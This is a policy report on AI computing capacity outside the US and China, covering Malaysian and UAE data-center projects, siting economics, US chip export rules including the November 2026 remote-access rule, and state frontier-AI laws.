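*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) draws the same distinction for the whole AI supply chain. Vietnamese firms hold one position in the chain, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Swiss firms hold nine, while Switzerland's territory hosts one.

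### Capacity by country

National figures are scarce. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, attributes this to company secrecy, the lack of common reporting standards, governments' security concerns and the newness of the field. Governments may not have the data themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said officials lacked proper records of who buys advanced chips in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

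The available figures also measure different things. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing power below 5%. The best figures for Southeast Asia cover data centers of all kinds. *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, collects several of them, mostly from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield.

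| Host | Working capacity | What the figure covers | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | under 1 million H100e | 5% of world AI capacity, as an upper limit | 2025, Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Italy, South Korea, Australia | no major known site | Publicly known concentrations of AI chips | June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Malaysia | 1,110 MW | All data centers in the state of Johor | First half of 2026, Huxiu |
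| Singapore | 1,000–2,000 MW | All data centers (estimates disagree) | 2026, Huxiu |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | – | – | – |
| France, Germany, United Kingdom, Norway | – | – | – |
| Japan, Taiwan, Canada | – | – | – |
| Indonesia, Thailand, India, Brazil | – | – | – |

A dash means the figure is missing, not that there are no chips. Epoch AI's import database, updated on November 12, 2026, may contain some of the missing figures.

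The limit for the EU is rough because it applies a share from 2025 to the total at the end of that year. It fits the cluster count by Pilz and colleagues, who found about 1 million H100e in March 2025, 50,000 of them in the EU. More recently, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that all major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's latest figure for that campus is 0.82 million H100e.

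Pilz and colleagues find that Britain, Germany and Japan now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing, although European governments and universities used to own some of the world's leading supercomputers. The World Bank notes that Europe has few large cloud providers of its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two thirds of the world cloud market, so much of the AI capacity for rent in Europe probably belongs to them. Most countries elsewhere also rely on American clouds, although Chinese providers have gained ground in East Asia and the Pacific.

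### Malaysia

American and Chinese technology giants are spending billions of dollars on data centers in Malaysia (Satariano and Wu, 2026, *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*). Most of the construction is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since released capacity only in small amounts, most recently 200 megawatts in August 2026. According to Huxiu, land in Johor costs between a fiftieth and a twentieth as much as in Singapore, and electricity costs about half as much.

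Estimates of Malaysia's capacity depend on the stage at which it is measured. In November 2026, the trade minister put the maximum power demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Huxiu gives much lower figures from the power company TNB.

| Stage | Power |
|---|---|
| Maximum demand of 117 data centers | about 23,500 MW |
| Supply that TNB has approved, for 59 projects | 8,300 MW |
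| Supply that TNB has connected | 4,500 MW |
| Power that data centers actually draw | 1,054 MW |

The last figure is 23% of the connected supply and less than 5% of the maximum. A lack of customers probably doesn't explain the low use, since only 0.7% of the finished space in Johor is vacant. Developers secure connections for campuses they fill over several years, and some developers may never use them. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, because the profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. He expected that up to half of the future capacity operators in Southeast Asia have signed for "may not happen" under the new US rules.

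Johor's 1,110 megawatts of working capacity would equal about 1.4 million H100e if every hall held the same mix of chips as the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. That would be nearly a quarter of all capacity outside the US and China. The true number is lower because many of the halls run ordinary cloud services, including social media and online shopping.

A large part of the AI capacity is probably at the DayOne campus, whose 473 megawatts are more than two fifths of Johor's total. DayOne is a spin-off of the Chinese data center company GDS, and another large builder, Bridge, is the overseas arm of China's Chindata. Huxiu reports that Chinese-backed builders finish a data center in 8–12 months by assembling it from prefabricated modules, while Western firms take 24–36 months. But large transformers take 29–48 months to arrive, so a company can build that quickly only if it ordered them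 long before construction began.

Among American companies, Google has announced a $15 billion data center investment in Malaysia (*Google unveils $15b data center investment in Malaysia*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, expects Google and Microsoft to drive the next wave of AI capacity there. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that 36% of US hyperscalers' overseas capacity could move to the United States, and that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline (*Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring*, Xinhua, 2026). As a rough estimate, American hyperscalers account for about 28% of the pipeline (10% ÷ 36%), if Kenanga applied the 36% directly to their Malaysian capacity. Mustaffa's source thought that operators had reserved about half of their future power for Chinese customers.

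Some Malaysian-owned buildings also serve Chinese companies. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. The US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, in November 2026.

New investment had slowed before the blacklisting. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first half of 2026 and 123.5 billion in the first nine months, so third-quarter approvals were 27.7 billion, down from an average of 47.9 billion per quarter in the first half. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, since a single large project can change the total.

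Malaysia still has the most capacity under construction in Southeast Asia. Huxiu reports 1,039 megawatts, or 44% of the region's total, while The Jakarta Post puts Malaysia's share at more than half. Thailand is second in Huxiu's figures with 859 megawatts, so it could soon become a major host too.

### What draws capacity abroad

Cheap land and electricity matter less to an AI data center than they seem to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in each of ten countries. The model adds twelve years of revenue to the remaining value of the business, then subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, operation and taxes. The result for the United States is about $10 billion.

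Construction speed matters most. Once fully running, the site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a one-year delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. Because money is worth less the later it comes, the delay reduces the project's value by about $550 million. The table compares this loss with the effects of other changes to the American site.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
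| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate, which makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |

Differences in wages and land prices have little effect because chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the capital cost, and they cost about the same everywhere. By this model, a company should be willing to pay twice the US price for electricity if that lets it open a data center a year sooner.

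The model's estimated time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure averages the time for a site that waits for a grid connection and one that starts with on-site gas turbines. The figures exclude early planning and permits, as well as the year or so that a site needs to reach full capacity. The US figure assumes a state with favorable rules, such as Texas.

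The resulting ranking closely follows these times. The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

Such small margins deserve caution. Many of the timelines come from announced projects, which may run late. The estimated losses are also uneven, at $353 million for the first six months of delay, $190 million for the next six, and $334 million for another six. The researchers trust the general pattern more than any single number. One of their examples exaggerates the differences between countries. It compares the first phase at Abilene, which took 13 months, with a data center in Mumbai that the company Colt took six years to open. Colt's six years start with the purchase of the land,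 a stage the model leaves out.

In the model, American companies have little financial reason to leave the United States as long as they can get power there, but that is becoming harder. Power plants and other sources that joined the US grid in 2023 had waited five years on average, compared with less than two in 2000–2007, and buyers of large transformers now wait more than two years. Companies may also build abroad to serve customers there, since some services need short response times and some countries require companies to keep data within their borders. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%, which is more than the UAE's whole advantage.

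These ties explain why Kenanga thinks hyperscalers could move only 36% of their overseas capacity back. In November 2026, President Trump announced a plan to restrict US companies from building data centers abroad, but Xinhua reports that the details are not final.

Chinese companies go abroad to get access to Nvidia chips that they could not import, a reason the model does not cover. Malaysia is not among its ten countries, so the model cannot show how much of Johor's growth would have happened without Chinese demand.

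### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's main AI project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI announced it in May 2025 as a planned 1-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due to run in 2026. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, was to build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The UAE therefore supplies the land, the power and much of the capital, and American companies run the computing.

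With the same mix of chips as Abilene, the first 200 megawatts would provide about 250,000 H100e, and the full gigawatt about 1.2 million. It is unclear how much of this is running in late 2026. The site is not among the five largest in Epoch AI's satellite database, so if the database includes it, its working capacity must be below 0.77 million H100e.

The Carnegie ranking, which the UAE leads, does not account for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which makes it harder to bring in construction materials. Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data center as an example of damage that ordinary insurance often does not cover.

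The researchers tested two scenarios. In a short war, the project takes six months longer, construction costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital investment each year. The UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. In a long war, the delay is one year and both cost increases double. The UAE falls 7.8% behind and ranks sixth. A delay of a year and a half without the added costs would leave it in fourth place, so insurance and shipping matter a great deal.

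Even the long-war scenario may understate the cost of insurance. The paper cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insuring the whole investment at that rate would cost 5% of it, five times the figure in the long-war scenario. But owners might insure only part of a site, and rates could fall once the fighting ends.

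Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target a rival's data centers as AI infrastructure expands. A 1-gigawatt campus overseas puts tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in one place, and the company that depends on them has to rely on another country's air defenses. A war in the Gulf could also affect projects elsewhere, because Gulf investors help finance them. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt these investments and slow data center construction, but probably would not derail it.

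### Announced and working projects

The largest plans outside the United States and China are far larger than anything known to be running. For South Korea and Saudi Arabia, the table uses the planned entries in Epoch AI's old GPU Clusters database because more recent totals are hard to find.

| Projects | Announced | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers of all kinds in Johor | 4,198 MW, including working sites | 1,110 MW, first half of 2026 |
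| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | – |
| AI clusters in Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million H100e | – |
| AI clusters in South Korea | 5.1 million H100e | No major known site, June 2026 |
| AI Gigafactories in the EU | 76 expressions of interest | No construction by June 2026 |

The plans in the old database for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and South Korea total about 35 million H100e, six times the capacity that all countries outside the US and China had in mid-2026.

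The European row shows how long a public program can take to reach construction. In June 2025, companies and other groups sent the European Commission 76 nonbinding proposals for AI Gigafactories, large computing clusters it wants to support. That month, the first Nvidia chips arrived at Abilene. By December, Abilene had more than 200 megawatts of AI capacity, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Abilene now has 824 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

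Johor's plans are more credible than most, because builders have started on many of them. Capacity under construction there rose from 315 to 602 megawatts in half a year, and builders completed another 212 megawatts in the same period. But Johor ranks first in the Asia-Pacific region, ahead of Tokyo and Beijing, only when the total includes planned capacity. About a quarter of Johor's total is operating, and Singapore may still have more operating capacity.

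Forecasts based on announcements can include projects that have no completion date. The Federal Reserve note's chart of planned AI clusters assigns undated projects to 2030 if they are below 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s).

### Poorer countries

The World Bank has no direct count of accelerators in poorer countries, so it uses related measures. One is the capacity of co-location data centers, which rent space to many customers. High-income countries had 77% of this capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil had 18%, and lower-middle-income countries such as India had 5%. Low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

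Supercomputers are even more concentrated in high-income countries, which had 97% of the combined capacity of the Top500 list. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1%, although they have 48% of the world's people and 15% of its economic output. Operators submit systems to the list voluntarily, so the 97% is too high if Chinese operators leave out large systems.

A country without accelerators can in principle rent them abroad, and the World Bank describes computing power as highly tradable, but poorer countries rent little. The United States accounts for an estimated 87% of the world's cloud exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of these American exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost nothing.

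The co-location figures give a rough estimate of how many accelerators poorer countries have. Lower-middle-income countries have about 5% of co-location capacity and the United States has nearly 40%, so lower-middle-income countries have about 8% of the capacity outside the United States (5 ÷ 61). If they had the same share of the accelerators there, they would have about 700,000 H100e in mid-2026, much of it in India. The same calculation gives all low-income countries together fewer than 15,000 H100e. Both numbers are probably too high, because accelerators are more concentrated in a few rich countries than ordinary data centers are.

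## How far do US chip rules reach?

American companies designed nearly all the accelerators installed outside the United States and China, so US export rules can apply to most of the roughly 5.8 million H100e there. Whether a purchase needs a license depends on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and where the buyer has its headquarters. Since November 19, 2026, it also depends on who will use the chip remotely.

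### How US law applies to chips abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover goods in the United States and US-made goods anywhere. Most accelerators are made in Taiwan, so the regulations cover them mainly through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad is covered if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology or software. TSMC uses American machines and chip designers use American software, so nearly every advanced accelerator from Taiwan meets this test, even if its designer is not American.

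At first, the version of this rule for advanced chips applied only to goods bound for certain countries. A January 2025 rule extended it worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this extension when it removed most of the January 2025 rule in November 2026. Without the extension, a license requirement for Malaysia might not cover a chip shipped there directly from a Taiwanese factory.

Another version applies to companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Chip factories then needed a BIS license before sending them chips, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

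Under US law, a shipment from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and a change of user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a license, even if no American takes part.

Since 2023, the headquarters test has required a license for chips above the performance thresholds anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the license requirement by ordering the chips through its Tokyo subsidiary, as it could if the rule depended only on the destination.

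### Performance thresholds

BIS introduced its first broad controls on accelerators in October 2022. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explains that they also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Exporting a chip to China required a license if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on the measure of computing performance now called total processing performance (TPP).

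TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Counting 16-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip performs half as many of them. The 4,800 threshold is therefore about 0.3 H100e.

Nvidia's A800 and H800 stayed legal to export because their connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second. *Where the Chips Fall*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that BIS put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how much developers could do by combining many weaker chips. Manufacturers could also understate the connection speed, or sell chips whose speed the customer could change later.

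BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect that November and dropped the connection test. A chip is now in the top category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimeter of silicon) is at least 5.92. The density test stops a manufacturer from dividing a powerful processor into small chips that each stay under 4,800. A lower category covers some weaker chips, including those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

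| Nvidia chip | TPP | Computing power | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 H100e | None, just below 2,400 |
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 0.3 H100e | 4,800 |
| H100, H800, H200 | 15,832 | 1 H100e | 4,800 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 2.3 H100e | 21,000, the limit for easier licensing to China |

The H20 fell 32 points short of the lower category, so Nvidia could sell it to China freely until April 2025. The density test does not address CSIS's point about large numbers of weak chips. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought have the combined computing power of over 200,000 H100s.

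### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It would also have controlled the weights of closed AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it.

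The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions. Countries in Group D:5 and Macau remained largely cut off. Every other country had a basic limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved data center operators could exceed it. The hall in Malaysia that ByteDance planned to use, with 80,000 to 90,000 H100e, would alone have exceeded that country's basic limit.

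Chip companies and US allies protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster writes that during those 18 months it was unclear which parts still applied, because some repeated or reinforced earlier BIS policy.

BIS clarified on May 31, 2026 that it had not suspended the headquarters test, because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule. Chinese-owned companies still needed licenses everywhere outside the United States, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the license requirement also covered products containing the chips.

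Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month gap in enforcement, but that Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap. If the May 2025 announcement caused the confusion, the gap lasted little more than a year.

### H200 sales to China

In January 2026, BIS made it easier to get a license to export some AI chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. BIS previously applied a presumption of denial, so it normally refused these applications. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Blackwell chips are above these limits.

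Before a seller can export the chips, a laboratory in the United States must test them, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that it may test a sample from each batch. No company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country may control the laboratory. Sellers must also show that the exports will not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller ships for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so exporting the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored there would require US shipments of at least 1.2 million.

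The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy gives China powerful chips it could not otherwise get, and that it is ambiguous and hard to enforce. Nvidia and other supporters of such sales reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The volume cap limits how many of these chips China can get, but it rises with American purchases rather than staying at a level that BIS considers safe. So far, China's own import restrictions have limited sales more than the cap has.

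### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could still rent them in another country. The remote-access rule is meant to make the controls on such rentals match those on physical shipments. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule "that was not written by BIS".

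Under the rule, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into an overseas data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there count too. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which equals about 330 B200s or 760 H100s. That many H100s would draw only around half a megawatt. ByteDance's planned capacity in Malaysia is more than 100 times the threshold.

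An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several buildings, because linked data centers count together. A server maker also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into its own product. US rules often exempt foreign goods with a small share of American content, but according to Morrison Foerster, this control does not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires sellers to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Sellers can't simply avoid asking, because BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS will review license applications case by case, so the rule doesn't automatically ban Chinese companies from renting chips.

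BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. The new rule leaves that position partly in place and regulates the chips instead. If a data center starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks. The owner or operator then needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

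The rule covers data centers anywhere outside the United States if they serve customers headquartered in countries under US arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, by Johnson (2026), instead describes it as covering data centers located in those countries. That reading would exclude the Malaysian hall, which is exactly the kind of site the rule targets. The rule gives the 90-day period to data centers that were already serving these customers, whereas Johnson writes that it is for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

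The license requirement for remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters a lot to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations. Many accelerators that run recommender systems can also train language models, so enforcing the requirement depends on knowing what the chips are computing, and operators often cannot tell.

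The rule's second part requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Department can add countries to this list. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

The rule also affects factories that make chips for other companies. Under a January 2025 rule, a chipmaker or packaging company must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled accelerators. A Federal Register notice lists three ways to overcome this presumption, one of which is to show that BIS has approved the designer. The November rule reduces the options for designers in countries that face a license requirement. Huawei's Ascend 910C contained processors from TSMC, which shows why BIS cares who is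 really ordering a chip.

### What buyers need in each country

With the Diffusion Rule gone, no worldwide license requirement remains. BIS has restored the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns. The table sorts destinations by what a buyer needs to get a Blackwell-class chip in December 2026 if neither the buyer nor its parent is from a D:5 country or Macau.

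| Destination | Buyer from the United States | Buyer from another country |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including the EU's largest members, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Canada and Australia | No license | No license |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license, if the seller reports | License |
| D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kazakhstan | License | License |
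| D:5 countries, such as China, Iran and North Korea, and Macau | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |

License applications to export chips of H200 class or weaker to China and Macau get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. Sales to Chinese-owned buyers need a license in every row of the table. Even where the table shows that no license is required, a seller needs one if it knows that the data center will supply a D:5 company above the remote-access threshold, or that a company on the Entity List is involved.

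Israel and the United Arab Emirates are both in Group D:4, but the 2023 rule exempted Israel as a closer partner, and BIS announced in July 2026 that it had eased export controls for the UAE. Some buyers in the UAE may therefore now face lighter requirements than buyers in Saudi Arabia.

A license requirement lets the US government set conditions on a sale. In countries where no license is needed, including most of Europe and the richer parts of East Asia, it can do so only if the buyer or a known user triggers another control.

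### What the rules leave out

Export rules do not apply to a chip that an American company buys and installs in the United States, which has roughly 70% of the world's capacity. This leaves a gap in the remote-access rule. A supplier would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese developer, but the developer could try to rent them in Texas, where the rule does not apply.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Institute for Security and Technology describes it as covering some foreign use of computers in the United States. Two Republicans and two Democrats backed a Senate version, according to Mondaq. After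 the House vote, the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

Most buyers have no routine obligations under the controls after delivery. A Japanese cloud company that needed no license, for example, does not have to report what its customers train. It would need to consider US rules again only if it resold or moved the chips or took on a prohibited customer.

The November rule therefore does not affect most installed chips. Chinese companies used only about 5% of world capacity outside China at the end of 2025, and some of that may have been in the United States or running recommender systems. Chips that reached Malaysia before the rule may stay there without a new license if they serve non-Chinese customers. Selling them to another non-American owner in Malaysia would now count as a transfer that needs a license.

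US rules also do not cover chips made without American technology, but few advanced chips are made that way. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, still uses American machines, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US rules. BIS can threaten to cut off a foreign company's access to American technology if it buys Ascends, but it has little power over a Chinese company that uses them at home. The US legal claim over Chinese chips will also weaken as China replaces American equipment.

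### Disputes over the remote-access rule

Data center operators have reason to object to the low threshold. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites to be major subjects of public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s from the same operator together exceed the limit, although none could train a leading model with 100 chips. The rule's introduction refers to both "companies" and "an entity", so it is unclear whether such customers count together. Counting them separately could let a large developer split its orders among several firms, while counting them together may mean an operator needs a license because of many small customers.

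Operators also dispute BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims "contestable", and operators could cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing ones, since Chinese companies already needed a license to obtain the same chips. That is a reasonable argument for closing the gap from now on, but it does not show that past rentals broke the law. BIS partly recognizes this difference by allowing the 90-day period.

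A broader objection is that such controls hurt American companies. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argued that earlier remote-access bills would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries. The November rule does less harm of this kind than a general ban on foreign access would, because it exempts small users, recommender systems and customers from most countries. But American chip designers still lose some sales, and foreign buyers who need licenses have more reason to look for other suppliers.

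Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it would close "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology had called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. Both are arguments for controlling rentals, but neither is evidence that BIS can detect a Chinese customer behind a chain of shell companies.

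Detecting evasion will depend heavily on the host countries. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia had taken a hands-off position in 2025, but within days of the rule it said data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The article also reports analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny could slow an industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021. A week later, Malaysia advised operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and six other blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice is weaker than a legal ban, but operators that ignore it risk losing their supply of Nvidia chips.

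## Which governments regulate computing at home?

US export rules control who may receive most accelerators, but the host country's law mainly governs what happens in a data center afterwards. None of the main host countries is publicly known to require its data centers to report large training runs. Three American states, the European Union and South Korea regulate the companies that develop large models, and China regulates AI services for the public. Malaysia controls chips that leave or pass through the country, but not chips that stay there.

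National AI strategies can make governments appear to regulate more than they do. A subsidy for a national cluster, for example, adds accelerators but gives the government no say over what private clusters compute. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy and regulatory documents and sorted the measures in them by what they do about each part of the AI supply chain. A government can fund an activity, restrict it, monitor it, require something of the companies involved, make their work easier, or only state a goal. About a third of all references concerned four subjects: public investment, standards bodies, datasets, and hosting and data governance.

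### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains its text. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 33,000 H100s three months at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, so a developer that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed it.

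Every developer above the threshold must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

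These duties apply to the developer rather than the data center, so at the Memphis cluster they cover Anthropic but not SpaceX. Developers do not have to report how many chips they use or where the chips are. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, which gives the state some information about models not yet available outside the company. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized information about safety incidents each year.

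New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It can therefore cover a model trained in Texas. Developers will have to file disclosures with the state, according to *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, by the law firm Davis Polk. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that registration has opened, that large developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, and that a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so New York could add detail without passing another law.

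Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Supporters of these laws see disclosure as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed technical rules and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes a similar case for SB 53, which it says can produce the evidence that later laws need if government bodies can check what companies report. California has only begun to build that capacity. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves. The state has created a voluntary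 system of accredited auditors and a registry of AI auditors that starts in 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and emergency shutdowns.

The state laws may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a proposal to override state AI laws, though the proposal was not in force as of July 2026. Moses says that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. If the federal government overturned the state laws without replacing them, the United States, which has most of the world's accelerators, would have no binding safety rules specifically for frontier developers.

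### Federal promises and a lapsed reporting duty

The United States briefly had a rule on large clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who had a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That threshold is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. The reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, 2026).

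A separate proposal would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) justified it by pointing to foreign hackers who had rented American servers to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records, and tell the government when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They still would not have had to report training by American customers.

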